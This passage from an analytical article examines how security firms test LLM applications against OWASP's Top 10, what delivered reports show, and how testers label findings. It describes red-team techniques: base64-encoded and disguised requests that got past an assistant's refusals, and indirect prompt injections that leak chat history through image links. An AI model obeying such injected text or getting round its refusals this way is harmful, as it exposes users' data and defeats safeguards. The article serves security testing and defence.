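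Synack's later descriptions don't give the number of OWASP entries it covers. As of March 2026, its service page says the platform "aligns with vulnerabilities in" the OWASP list. Synack's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools to Find AI Security Vulnerabilities in 2026* describes the service as "covering the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications", which could mean all ten entries or the same eight. Synack has since merged with another testing firm, NetSPI, in a deal announced on 2 September 2026. The statement about eight entries is therefore good evidence of what the firm offered in 2023 and 2024, but not of what it does now.

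HackerOne still declares partial coverage for its smaller test, an add-on for applications in which AI plays a minor part. The add-on tests for six of the ten entries. It leaves out supply chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, excessive agency, and weaknesses in the numerical index that an application uses to search documents. HackerOne recommends the add-on for simple features such as chat or summaries, and the full test for systems that take actions or search large collections. This division is sensible if someone has correctly judged what the application can do.

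The add-on does include misinformation and unbounded consumption, which are roughly OWASP's newer names for the two risks that Synack left out, so the two firms disagreed about which entries a tester could skip. Cobalt sells an even narrower test that covers only prompt injection. A buyer who sees "OWASP LLM Top 10" in a firm's sales material still needs to ask how many of the ten risks the test covers.

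### Starting from the application instead of a list

Several firms start with threat modelling, which means working out what someone might attack in an application, how, and with what result. Testers at Anvil Secure first record the application's purpose, its model and its connections to other systems. They then mark the trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust, and note what the model can read, change or trigger. According to Damiris, this produces the list of test cases for the whole engagement.

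Damiris calls the approach "never generic or checklist driven", but one of its steps is to go through known attack paths, from prompt injection to manipulation of the model's memory. Much the same set would apply to any AI agent. A tester who builds a threat model needs to know what attackers can do, and may well have learned some of it from OWASP. Testers can therefore base their work plan on a threat model and still take ideas from the OWASP list.

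NCC Group, a large British testing firm, published *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), which proposes that testers treat the model itself as a potential attacker. The firm calls this method Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA). Anyone who can supply text to a model may be able to control it, so the tester asks what an attacker who controlled the model could reach. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* adds that a model should be trusted no more than the least trusted material it reads. If an assistant reads public product reviews and can also change a customer's account, a hostile reviewer may be able to change the account too.

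In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler (2025) turned this into a planning table. The columns list sources, which supply text to the model, such as account descriptions or a document database. The rows list sinks, which use the model's output, such as the formatting in the chat window or a component that changes settings. For each pair, the tester asks whether an attacker who controls the source could do harm at the sink. In Brauchler's example, seven of the twelve pairs carry a risk. One is that a planted document could leak a user's conversation through the formatting. Testers who follow LLM01's advice to try prompt injection can use the table to decide where to put the injected text and what to watch.

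The method requires more from the client. In 2024, Brauchler recommended that clients give testers architecture documents, the model's initial instructions and access to someone who knows the system. This inside knowledge saves time because models respond slowly and inconsistently and produce a lot of text for testers to read. Some attacks rarely work outside academic settings, and interviewing the architect about them takes less effort than trying them. A tester who sees only the chat window would have to guess at many of the sources and sinks.

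The talk's examples of possible attacks include running code in an internal cloud environment and retrieving administrators' passwords through a document search. They show that NCC Group's testers know of serious weaknesses, but not that testers who started from the Top 10 would have missed them. NCC Group hasn't abandoned lists. According to its service sheet, the firm offers MATA alongside assessments "in line with" ATLAS and OWASP, and settles the scope with each client.

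cirosec, a German firm, describes problems from recent audits of applications that use another company's model. It examines the web interface, the model's handling of text, and the tools that the model can call. In one audit, the application's rules for the browser allowed it to load images from an attacker's server. An injected prompt could therefore leak customers' email addresses through an image link, much as in OWASP's example of the summarised web page.

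Cirosec adds to that example the loose browser rule, which testers usually rate as a minor fault in an ordinary web application. A tester who worked through an LLM checklist and a web checklist separately could find both faults and still underrate them, because the serious harm comes from their combination.

cirosec's testers also read the source code where others might send attacks in batches and see what works. They look at the component that formats the model's answers, find out whether it can display only links and images or also buttons and forms, and choose attacks to match. This account says more about testers' work than most firms' method statements do. But several of its most striking cases, involving products from Salesforce, Google and Perplexity, come from other companies' research, and cirosec doesn't say how many audits it drew on. It cites OWASP only at the end, to support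 its emphasis on prompt injection. Its testers may or may not look at the list before they finish.

In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy, of the threat-modelling consultancy Shostack + Associates, raises a more practical objection to starting from a catalogue. The firm's staff use and respect OWASP's Top 10 and ATLAS, but in client work they found that engineers could spend an afternoon on a catalogue and come away mostly with threats they already knew or couldn't act on.

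The consultancy sells training and a book on threat modelling, and its remedy, PHANTOM-B, is itself an aid that fits on a wallet card. The objection also applies more to engineers than to testers. An engineer gains little from rediscovering a threat the team already handles, but a tester's job is to check whether the team handles it as well as it thinks.

### Should a buyer believe "we go beyond the list"?

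Kroll calls the Top 10 a "baseline" for its coverage and says its approach "goes beyond" the ten categories. This is almost certainly true in one sense, because testers need more than the Top 10 to attack an application.

Kroll also describes attacks that its testers tailored to particular clients. One client's application approved refunds from photographs of receipts, and the testers laid text over an invoice image so that the application paid without a manual review. At an online pharmacy, they got past a prompt-injection filter and made the chatbot give wrong information about medicines. Kroll says it completed more than 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025, which would have given its testers many chances to learn things that no public list contains. Kroll's account also agrees with Happe and Cito's interviews, in which testers with no service to advertise described combining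 checklists with their own exploration.

There are also reasons to doubt these claims. Kroll's *AI Security Testing* used nearly the same wording in March 2025, more than a year earlier, so the sentences are reused sales text. No firm has a commercial reason to say that it tests only what is on a free public list. "Beyond" is also vague, since it can mean testing for other kinds of weakness or only trying new attacks within the ten. The refund and pharmacy attacks both appear to be prompt injection, the first entry on the list. HackerOne's claim is stronger because it names its two extra areas and gives examples of the tests in them.

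Some of the firms have ties to the list. Synack announces in *How the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications Supports the AI Revolution* that it sponsors the list, and HiddenLayer and Cobalt's testers contribute to it. These firms know the list well, but they benefit if buyers think it is important and if buyers think they need more than the list.

A firm's claim that it uses the Top 10 as a baseline deserves more suspicion than its claim that it goes beyond the list. Testers are hired for their skill at devising attacks, and many enjoy it. Working through all ten entries is slower, can require access that the client won't give, and may produce nothing to report. Firms that have published the number of entries covered in a particular test have sometimes given it as eight or six. KoreLogic promises thorough testing against the Top 10, but in August 2026 its page still listed "model denial of service"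 and "insecure output handling", which OWASP had replaced or renamed in the 2025 edition. Its testers may use a newer list than the one on the page. A buyer can check by asking which edition the firm uses, which entries it tested in a recent engagement, and what its testers did for the entries where they found nothing.

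## What do delivered reports show?

A delivered report can show some of what sales material leaves unclear. Of the public reports on LLM applications, Abacus Group's *Large Language Model and Generative AI Penetration Testing Report* (2024) is the closest to one from an ordinary client engagement. The firm publishes a redacted copy as a sample of its work.

Between 17 September and 11 October 2024, Abacus Group tested an assistant that answers questions about a company's customer calls. For each question, the application looks up relevant passages in the call transcripts and gives them to the model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The tester had one ordinary user account and a walkthrough from the team responsible for the application.

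### A report that claims to follow OWASP

Abacus Group states that it tested "in accordance with" OWASP's web security testing guidelines and LLM Top 10. It also names PTES, a standard that none of Happe and Cito's twelve interviewees mentioned. The five stages it describes, from planning to damage analysis, would suit almost any penetration test.

The tester began by running an in-house scanner for common web application faults. It checked the encryption settings, open ports, exposed files and the security headers that tell a browser how to treat a page. This work takes up about half of the firm's account of the test and produced six of the eight findings.

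In the chat window, the tester based each attack on the result of the previous one. The assistant refused most questions unrelated to customer calls. The tester then hid a request for a haiku inside a message about improving customer service, and the assistant wrote one after some failed attempts. Hiding a request for dangerous instructions in the same way failed, but the assistant complied when the tester encoded a simpler version of the request in base64.

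The tester also asked for the developers' instructions to the model but did not get them, and then searched the transcripts for personal data. The privacy filter removed numbers written as digits but missed names, addresses and numbers the transcription software had spelled out. From one transcript the tester obtained a customer's full name, address and date of birth, and part of a Social Security number. A tester would be more likely to notice the spelled-out numbers by reading transcripts than by reading a risk list.

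Each finding has one OWASP identifier. The dangerous output comes under LLM01, prompt injection, and the personal data under LLM06, sensitive information disclosure. The other six findings have identifiers from OWASP's Top 10 for web applications: one for weak encryption settings, four for misconfiguration, and one for a script that the page loads from another site without an integrity check. The tester exploited only the two LLM weaknesses and rated both moderate. Two of the web weaknesses are rated moderate and four low.

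The other eight entries in the LLM list have no finding. Abacus Group used the edition before 2025, so some entry names and numbers differ from those in later editions.

| Entry | What Abacus Group reports |
|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | One finding |
| LLM02 Insecure output handling | A definition only |
| LLM03 Training data poisoning | Little risk, because the model is hosted remotely |
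| LLM04 Model denial of service | A definition only |
| LLM05 Supply chain vulnerabilities | Little risk, for the same reason |
| LLM06 Sensitive information disclosure | One finding |
| LLM07 Insecure plugin design | Little risk, for the same reason |
| LLM08 Excessive agency | A definition only |
| LLM09 Overreliance | A definition, and a passing mention in the LLM01 finding |
| LLM10 Model theft | Little risk, for the same reason |

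Remote hosting is a good reason to set aside model theft, since an attacker who broke into the application would not find the model there. It is a weaker reason to set aside the supply chain entry, because Abacus Group's own definition of that entry includes third-party models, and this application appears to depend on one. The model's location also has little to do with the safety of plugins, which belong to the application. If the assistant had no plugins, the report should have given that as the reason for setting them aside.

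For the four entries with no verdict, a reader can't tell whether the tester looked and found nothing or never looked. The tester did confirm that the server rejects requests without a valid session, partly because an outsider could otherwise run up the model's costs. That bears on LLM04, but it doesn't show what a logged-in user could do. Abacus Group also concludes that the tester could not modify any sensitive data, which bears on LLM08, although the firm doesn't make the connection.

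The most serious gap is insecure output handling, where an application passes on the model's text without checking it. A script in an answer might then run in the user's browser. The tester had a reason to try this because the page lacked a Content Security Policy, a header that restricts which scripts can run, but the firm describes no such attempt.

Even LLM01, which has a finding, was only partly tested. The tester typed every reported attack into the chat, but customers' words also reach the model through the transcripts, so a caller could try to plant an instruction by reading it out over the phone. Abacus Group's definition of prompt injection includes such indirect attacks. With a single user account, the tester may have had no way to add a transcript, but saying so in the report would have told the client about the gap.

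The report contains no numbered tests from OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide. The guide's test WSTG-CONF-07 covers one of the missing headers, but the finding is labeled only A5:2021, from the web Top 10. The tester may well have run checks that match the guide's, since a scanner for common web faults would cover many of them. The phrase "in accordance with" could truthfully describe that overlap, but it isn't evidence that the tester followed the guide's procedures.

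The tester seems to have used the guides mainly for reporting, with a partial check for coverage. The findings are labelled with the identifiers, and the paragraphs on method mention the guides. The firm dismissed four entries, so somebody went through at least part of the list. The dismissal comes after the last attack in the firm's account, which is consistent with a late check, though the tester could have made the same judgement while planning.

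The choice of attacks also suggests that the tester did not follow a guide step by step. The edition that Abacus Group used had no separate entry for leaking the developers' instructions, but the tester tried to obtain them anyway. OWASP's AI Testing Guide, which includes a test for encoded prompts, came out about a year after this engagement.

### Reports organised around the client's own questions

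The longest public reports come from large reviews of systems that run AI models. In the first half of 2025, two firms tested the same WhatsApp service, which sends a user's unread messages to a model on Meta's servers and returns a summary. The service runs on protected hardware meant to keep the messages secret even from Meta.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by the security firm Trail of Bits. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it. They first mapped the system's components, possible attackers and attack scenarios, then examined the infrastructure and the code. Their goals were questions about this system, such as whether Meta could route a chosen user to particular hardware. The report doesn't name a published guide in its goals or in its account of what the review covered.

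The firm gave the 28 findings its own numbers, from TOB-WAPI-1 to TOB-WAPI-28, and sorted them into six categories of its own. Eleven concern cryptography. A few involve the model more directly. For example, the servers stored models as pickle files, a Python format that can run hidden code when a program loads it.

NCC Group's review of the same service took 115 person-days. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) organise much of the report around seven privacy and security promises that Meta wanted to make. One is that nobody can attack a chosen user without attempting to compromise the whole service. They also don't name an OWASP guide in their accounts of scope, method or the use of LLMs.

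Only one of NCC Group's 21 findings is about prompt injection. Someone who joins a WhatsApp group late may not see earlier messages, but the model may read them along with the newcomer's when it summarizes the chat for another member. The newcomer could therefore post a message instructing the model to put a link in the summary, with earlier messages hidden in the web address. If the other member clicked the link, those messages would go to the newcomer's server. Meta fixed this by making links in summaries unclickable.

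The firm files this prompt injection finding under "Data Exposure", one of its own categories, and does not add an OWASP label. It rates the risk low, although OWASP ranks prompt injection first. Bakos Lang and colleagues reason that all LLMs are open to prompt injection and that this one has no access to sensitive functions.

The report does show NCC Group applying the method it advertises. Brauchler is one of its eight authors, it cites his article on treating models as potential attackers, and the finding concerns what an attacker could reach through the model's output. The firm's service sheet also mentions ATLAS and OWASP, but neither appears in the report's description of scope and method. A firm may therefore name a guide in its sales material without visibly using it in a particular engagement.

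Trail of Bits and NCC Group reported some of the same faults. For example, both found that the WhatsApp client didn't check the processor's firmware version against the processor's certificate. Trail of Bits labels this finding TOB-WAPI-8 and NCC Group labels it NCC-E021658-C6J, so Meta had to read both descriptions to see that they were the same. The LLM Top 10 wouldn't have helped much in matching them, because it has no specific entry for such a fault.

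None of the 28 titles in the Trail of Bits report mentions prompt injection, and readers can't tell from its list of limitations whether the team tried it. A coverage table with an explicit line on LLM01, the OWASP entry for prompt injection, would have shown whether it did.

Both reports are nonetheless more open about their limits than Abacus Group's. Hess and colleagues list four kinds of work they left out, including physical tampering and a full analysis of the open-source software around the model. NCC Group tells its client, without referring to OWASP, that it did not consider supply chain attacks in depth. Supply chain is one of the OWASP entries that Abacus Group dismissed.

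NCC Group also reviewed a Google system that lets phones send AI tasks to Google's servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives the scope of the review for each part of the system and the limitations for most parts. For example, the team could not confirm that user data stays out of programs it hadn't examined, and it had to rely on Google's word for some claims.

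Tagwercher Web Application Security's *Atlas AI, LLM Security Review* (2026), a sample report from a one-person firm, has the coverage table that these reports lack. It describes 12 billable hours of work over three days and states how deeply the consultant tested each entry in the LLM Top 10. The client appears to be invented, since its web address ends in ".example", which is reserved for illustrations, so the sample shows what the firm would like to deliver. Even so, its table lists LLM04 as both "no findings" and "out of scope", which would leave a client unsure whether it was tested.

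| Report | Guide named | Identifiers on findings | Untested areas declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus Group, call-transcript assistant | OWASP's web guidelines and LLM Top 10; PTES | LLM Top 10 on two, web Top 10 on six | Four LLM entries dismissed, four without a verdict |
| Hess and colleagues, for Trail of Bits, WhatsApp | None in goals or coverage | The firm's own | Physical attacks, planned features, third-party software, full analysis of the model's software |
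| Bakos Lang and colleagues, for NCC Group, WhatsApp | None in scope or method | The firm's own | Outside companies' services, code dependencies, supply chain attacks in depth |
| Anderson and colleagues, for NCC Group, Google | None in scope or method | Titles in the main text, no guide codes | Phone apps, one hardware platform, one encryption protocol |
| Tagwercher Web Application Security, invented client | LLM Top 10, 2025 edition | LLM Top 10, with numbers from two editions | A table by entry, with one contradictory row |

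### How public reports differ from the confidential majority

Meta and Google had made strong promises about privacy, which a public report from an outside firm helps to support. They also paid for far more work than most clients do. NCC Group's WhatsApp review took more than five times the work of the largest ordinary test in Happe and Cito's study, and its testers had the source code. A tester who has a week and can only use the chat window has less chance to plan separately for each system, and may depend more on a ready-made list.

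Published reports also go through more editing. For Google, NCC Group first wrote private reports and then spent 15 person-days producing and reviewing a public summary. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a web page announcing the review, gives the total effort as 100 person-days but lists only the testing phases, so a reader would assume that all 100 were spent on testing, when 85 were. The summary also includes a section where Google responds to the findings and describes its plans.

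NCC Group's WhatsApp report still has "Client Confidential" at the foot of its pages, so it may be close to what Meta received. But Meta had time to fix problems before either WhatsApp report came out. Trail of Bits delivered a draft of its report in March 2025 and the final version in August, after checking the fixes twice. By then Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 findings and partly resolved four. The other eight were all low-risk or informational.

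Shorter public accounts leave out even more. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that Meta has patched the several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. That may be accurate, but the article omits eight minor findings that were still open at the last check. Trail of Bits also summarises an audit of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with an AI assistant, in which threat modelling and simulated attacks led to four prompt-injection techniques that could steal a user's private email.

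Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* describes an attack on a customer's live system that combined LLM and web weaknesses. To protect the customer, the firm demonstrates the attack on an invented medical assistant. SecuRing's *From the AI Red Teaming Diary* presents five anonymised findings from client work. The first, for which it cites LLM01 in the 2025 list, is an injection through the name that a user gives an assistant in a bank's application. Accounts like these are good evidence of what testers can find, but they seldom show everything the testers tried, because a firm has little reason to publish an attack that failed.

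Guides probably appear more often in confidential reports than in public ones. The three large reviews are unusual commissions from companies with their own security experts, while an ordinary client who buys a test advertised as covering the OWASP list is likely to get a report that uses OWASP labels. Abacus Group's client got one, but a single report that the firm chose to show to future customers can't establish what is typical.

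### What Cobalt found across its engagements

Cobalt's pooled results are less selective, because they include clients who would never publish a report. They come from one company's customers, however, and give no details of individual tests. Cobalt lists the most common findings from its AI and LLM tests in 2024, at all levels of severity:

| Finding | Share of findings | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
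| SQL injection | 19.4% | Web |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | LLM |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | LLM |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | Web |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% | LLM |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | LLM |
| Overreliance | 2.4% | LLM |
| Not shown in the chart | 32.8% | Unknown |

SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting are both much older than LLM applications. In SQL injection, an attacker's input changes a command the application sends to its database. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves a script in the application, and other people's browsers later run it.

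The findings with LLM labels add up to 38.1%, and the two with web labels add up to 29.1%. The remaining 32.8% could belong to either group, so ordinary web faults could make up anywhere from 29.1% to 61.9% of the total. A tester who looked only for the LLM weaknesses on this chart could therefore miss a large part of what Cobalt's testers reported.

The loss might be smaller than 29.1%, though, because the two kinds of label overlap. Suppose a model writes database commands from users' questions, and a tester gets it to write a harmful one. The tester could call the result SQL injection or insecure output handling. The same overlap occurs when a script reaches the browser through the model's answer. A tester who followed the LLM entry on output handling would find both faults. The chart doesn't show how many of the SQL injections came through the model rather than through an ordinary search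 box.

In *As Strong as Your Weakest Parameter*, the security firm Praetorian describes examining a chat application that already screened messages for prompt injection. The application's critical vulnerability was a single misconfigured parameter in its connection to the AI service. Praetorian warns that a test limited to injecting prompts can miss such faults. Someone who used the LLM list broadly might still find one, but a web checklist would also be a natural place to start.

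Cobalt interprets the SQL injection figure as a sign that companies neglect basic security when they add AI, and in *The LLM Security Blind Spot* it blames the rush to deploy. But testers have looked for SQL injection for many years, with good tools, and can usually tell when they have found it. Some of the difference between 19.4% for SQL injection and 11.5% for prompt injection may therefore reflect how easily testers find and confirm each weakness.

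Cobalt doesn't say how many LLM tests or findings the chart is based on. All seven percentages match a pool of 165 findings, 32 of them SQL injections, and no smaller total fits. A much larger pool could produce the same rounded figures, but then a total as small as 165 would be unlikely to match all seven by chance. If the pool was that small, a few badly written applications could have supplied most of the SQL injections, and a typical LLM application might have none.

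Companies in Cobalt's 2025 survey most often named the disclosure of sensitive information as a concern, but only 4.2% of the findings in the chart have that label. Cobalt says this is because testers more often find the routes to a data leak, such as prompt injection. A label's low share therefore doesn't mean that the harm it describes is rare.

In newer figures from Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), prompt injection makes up 37.6% of findings, well ahead of insecure output handling at 10.2%, sensitive information disclosure at 6.2% and excessive agency at 4%. Insecure plugin design and model theft together make up 0.5%. These shares add up to 58.5%, compared with 38.1% for the LLM labels on the earlier chart.

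The article gives no share for SQL injection or cross-site scripting, so readers can't tell from it whether web faults have become less common. Cobalt still warns that LLM applications are open to SQL injection as well as prompt injection. The base of the new percentages is also unclear. They could be shares of all findings in AI tests or only of those with LLM labels, and Cobalt describes the underlying report as using five years of test data. The rise from 11.5% to 37.6% may therefore partly reflect a change in how findings were counted.

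This pool also seems fairly small, since the published shares and the proportion of each that Cobalt rates as severe are consistent with a total of about 400 findings. The article calls plugin flaws and model theft "catastrophic", with 50% rated severe. In a pool of that size, 50% could mean one severe finding out of two.

Cobalt rated 32% of findings in LLM tests as serious (high or critical risk) in both its 2025 and 2026 reports. It puts the figure across all its tests at 12%. Clients had resolved 21% of the serious LLM findings in the 2025 report and 38.4% in the 2026 data, the lowest rate for any kind of test in both years. Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low rates largely to faults inside the models, which clients often can't fix themselves.

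Meta did much better in the Trail of Bits review, fully resolving six of the eight high-severity findings and partly resolving the other two. Most of the fixes were to software that Meta controlled, and it was preparing to launch the service and publish the report. A company that rents its model and keeps its report private has fewer ways to fix such findings and less outside pressure to do so.

Repairs also appear to take longer than before. Cobalt's 2025 report said that clients who fixed a serious LLM finding took 19 days on average, and its 2026 article put the figure at 36 days. Cobalt attributes the increase to clients starting on harder problems after previously fixing only the easy ones. But Cobalt described the 19-day figure as a mean in 2025 and described both figures as medians in 2026, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

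## How is a finding given a guide identifier?

Cobalt's percentages depend on the label given to each finding, and the guides allow testers a lot of freedom in choosing one. A successful attack on an LLM application often exploits several weaknesses at once, and a single guide may have an entry for each.

The safest approach is to write the finding before opening the guide. The tester then separates cause from consequence, chooses a guide and an edition, and assigns a primary identifier and any secondary ones. The tester judges severity separately, and records even findings that fit no entry. This order is a recommendation and may not match what most testers do.

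### A worked example

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads uploaded documents and answers questions about them. A tester mentions in a chat an invented project name that appears nowhere else, then uploads a supplier's contract containing a hidden instruction and asks for a summary. The assistant's answer includes a link to an image on the tester's server. The browser fetches the image automatically, and the image's address contains the project name. An attacker who got an employee to upload such a contract could read part of that employee's chat history.

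The written finding should give facts that another tester can check: who supplied the document, what the user had to do, what information left the application, and how often the attack worked. For example, the attack might work in eight attempts out of ten, while an identical contract without the hidden instruction never causes a request. This comparison rules out an ordinary feature of the application as the cause. A tester who starts with the title "LLM01: Prompt Injection" may describe the injection well but forget to mention that the chat window loads images from any address.

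In this attack, text in the document takes control of the model's answer, the chat window loads an image from an address that the model wrote, and chat history reaches an outsider. The injection and the image loading are causes, and the leak is their consequence. A tester can check this by asking what the company could repair. It can stop the chat window from loading outside images, and it can make injection harder, although OWASP says in the 2025 edition that it is unclear whether any method prevents injection completely. It can stop this leak only by dealing with one of those causes.

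The tester next chooses an edition of the guide. If the engagement contract names one, the tester uses it. Otherwise, the natural choice is the current edition, from August 2026.

In that edition, the injection is LLM01:2026 and the image loading is LLM10:2026, improper output handling. According to Invicti, LLM10 now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output. The leak is LLM02:2026, sensitive information disclosure. Respan explains that LLM08:2026, hidden context exposure, concerns material the application gives the model without showing it to the user, such as the developers' instructions. Users can see their own chat history, so LLM08 would apply only if the leaked text included some of that hidden material.

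The tester makes LLM01:2026 the primary identifier, because the injection is where the attacker gains control, and lists the other two as secondary.

The codes in the OWASP AI Testing Guide refer to tests, not weaknesses. AITG-APP-02, on indirect prompt injection, fits the example, but the tester should list it as performed only if they ran it. Otherwise, the report can recommend it for the retest. Four other titles in OWASP's repository also look relevant: sensitive data leak (AITG-APP-03), input leakage (AITG-APP-04), unsafe outputs (AITG-APP-05) and runtime exfiltration (AITG-DAT-02). The titles are similar, so a tester needs to read the tests before choosing.

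The 2025 edition of the Top 10 lists the MITRE ATLAS codes AML.T0051.000 for direct injection and AML.T0051.001 for indirect injection. The longer code is better than plain AML.T0051 because it shows whether the attacker typed into the chat or planted a document. The tester can look for a second code, for the image request, among ATLAS's techniques for getting data out.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is MITRE's general catalogue of software weaknesses. Its closest entries are CWE-1427, for failing to neutralise input that goes into a prompt, and CWE-1426, for failing to validate the output of generative AI. MITRE discourages assigning CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, to individual vulnerabilities, even though it seems to fit the leak, because a loss of confidentiality is a consequence and CWE is meant to record causes. OWASP's list is less strict and has entries for both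 causes and consequences.

| Guide | Hidden text controls the answer | Chat window loads the image | Chat history leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10, 2026 edition | LLM01:2026 (primary) | LLM10:2026 | LLM02:2026 |
| AI Testing Guide 1.0 | AITG-APP-02 | AITG-APP-05 | AITG-APP-03 or AITG-DAT-02 |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001 | No code assigned | A technique for getting data out |
| CWE | CWE-1427 | CWE-1426 | None, because this is a consequence |

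Testers should check every code against its publisher's own catalogue, since catalogues change and secondary accounts contain mistakes. OWASP made this somewhat easier in its 2026 edition by putting references to other frameworks in a single appendix. In the 2025 edition they were in the individual entries, and OWASP's table of contents shows none for LLM05, LLM06 or LLM08, so a tester who filed the worked example under LLM05:2025 would have found no ATLAS code there. According to Invicti, the 2026 appendix maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE, and states which version of each it used.

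OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls, or safeguards, in 25 frameworks. A tester can use it to add identifiers that a client's compliance team recognises, but these refer to safeguards relevant to a risk, not to the weakness the tester found. If the tester starts from the wrong OWASP entry, every identifier that follows from it will be wrong too.

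These identifiers don't determine severity, which here depends on how confidential the chats are, how easily an attacker could get a document to an employee, and how reliably the attack works. Severity can vary widely even within one entry, and Invicti reports that hidden context exposure can rate anywhere from informational to critical. Teams that want a numerical score can use OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, one of the nine frameworks in the appendix.

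### Where competent testers differ

Another tester could make LLM10:2026 the primary identifier for equally good reasons. The company can block outside images but may never fully prevent injection, so sending the problem to the team responsible for the chat window may help more. A tester whose client cares most about privacy might choose LLM02:2026.

OWASP's own examples support more than one of these choices. The 2025 edition's LLM01 examples include a web page that leaks a conversation through an image link. The edition describes almost the same attack under LLM05, improper output handling, where a web page's hidden instruction makes a summarising tool collect sensitive content from the page or the conversation and send it to an attacker's server. The overlap goes back at least to version 1.1 of the list, in which OWASP (2023) put "Exfiltration via Image" under prompt injection and "Sensitive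 Data Capture" under insecure output handling.

The 2026 edition draws a clearer boundary. As Respan describes it, checking what goes into the model belongs to prompt injection, and unsafe use of what comes out belongs to improper output handling. That is enough to classify a finding with one fault, but the worked example has a fault on each side, so the tester still has to choose between the two identifiers.

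Cobalt's 2025 report shows how labels can vary within a single firm. Cobalt describes four anonymised cases from its customers, and in three of them the testers manipulated a model through its prompts:

- An AI tutor discussed subjects that were unsuitable for its students. Cobalt labels this LLM01:2025, prompt injection.
- A fraud detection system revealed personal data and part of its database structure. This case has two labels, LLM01:2025 and LLM02:2025, sensitive information disclosure.
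- A financial analysis tool went beyond its intended scope after the tester led it there in small steps. The only label is LLM06:2025, excessive agency.

The financial tool's finding could also have been labeled prompt injection, because the tester used carefully chosen prompts to get past the tool's restrictions. Cobalt's label is still reasonable, since part of the remedy was to limit what the tool could do and access. But only two of these three cases are labeled prompt injection, and someone who read the descriptions would probably count all three.

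Labels also appear in different parts of a write-up. Cobalt uses the same headings for every case, including one for the vulnerability and its exploitation and another for the impact. It puts the prompt injection labels under the first and the excessive agency label under the second. A report template could prevent this by having separate fields for the attacker's way in, the fault to repair and the consequence, each with its own identifier. Abacus Group gives each finding a single identifier, which is easier to count but doesn't show which of the three it describes.

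These choices can change a firm's statistics considerably. Suppose a firm has ten findings from one year:

- four leaks like the one in the worked example,
- three injections that only make an assistant write something unsuitable,
- two disclosures without any injection, such as a document search that shows one customer's files to another,
- one answer that runs a script in the user's browser because the application didn't clean it, again without an injection.

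| Labelling rule | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure | Improper output handling | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker gains control | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| The fault that is easiest to repair | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The consequence, if information leaked | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Every entry that applies | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |

Prompt injection makes up 70% of the findings under one rule and 30% under two others, although the applications and attacks are the same. If the firm counts every applicable entry, ten findings produce 18 labels, so percentages based on labels don't show each entry's share of findings. Any of these rules can work if the firm states it and applies it consistently. Cobalt doesn't state a rule for the chart in its 2025 report, so readers can't tell how a different one would have changed the order.

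Testers can differ in how many findings they report as well as in how they label them. One tester might report the worked example as a single finding, and another might report the injection and the image loading separately. If the company then blocks outside images but the injection still works, the first tester's finding is partly fixed, while the second tester would close one finding and leave the other open. The company's records would show different repair rates for the same repair.

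Invicti reports that the 2026 edition attributes prompt injection's low ranking in its incident data to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard against prompt injection that fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the choice between cause and consequence may also help explain the ranking. If the people who classified the incidents filed leaks by their consequence, many successful injections would have counted as disclosures. Invicti's account doesn't include a rule for incidents that fit two entries, so this explanation remains possible.

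A firm could measure how well its testers agree by having two of them label the same written findings separately. It would count how often they chose the same primary identifier, then correct for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each tester labels 70% of the findings as prompt injection and puts the rest in the same second category. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on 58% of the findings (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

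Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two testers agreed on 80% of the findings, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Cobalt gives no measure of agreement for its chart, so small differences between categories, such as the three percentage points between insecure output handling and prompt injection, deserve little weight.

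### Findings that fit no entry

Some findings don't belong in the chosen guide, such as the unchecked firmware version that two firms found in WhatsApp's service. A tester can often use a CWE code or an entry from OWASP's Top 10 for web applications instead, as Abacus Group did for its six web findings. If nothing fits, the tester should write "no matching entry" in the report and give a short reason. Stretching a broad entry such as supply chain to cover the finding inflates that entry's count and can send the problem to the wrong team.

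Findings about agents may belong in a separate list, OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts through tools, keeps a memory between sessions and triggers further events. Many real incidents could belong in either list, so OWASP recommends reading both. If the assistant in the worked example had emailed the chat history to the attacker, the tester would have had reason to consult the agentic list and to consider LLM03:2026 (excessive agency) as another identifier.

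By Respan's figures, about one in seven of the incidents OWASP collected for the 2026 edition had too little detail to classify. Testers have an advantage over people who classify public incidents, because they saw the attack and can repeat it. They lose much of that advantage if they label their findings months later from a brief summary.

### How the numbers changed between editions

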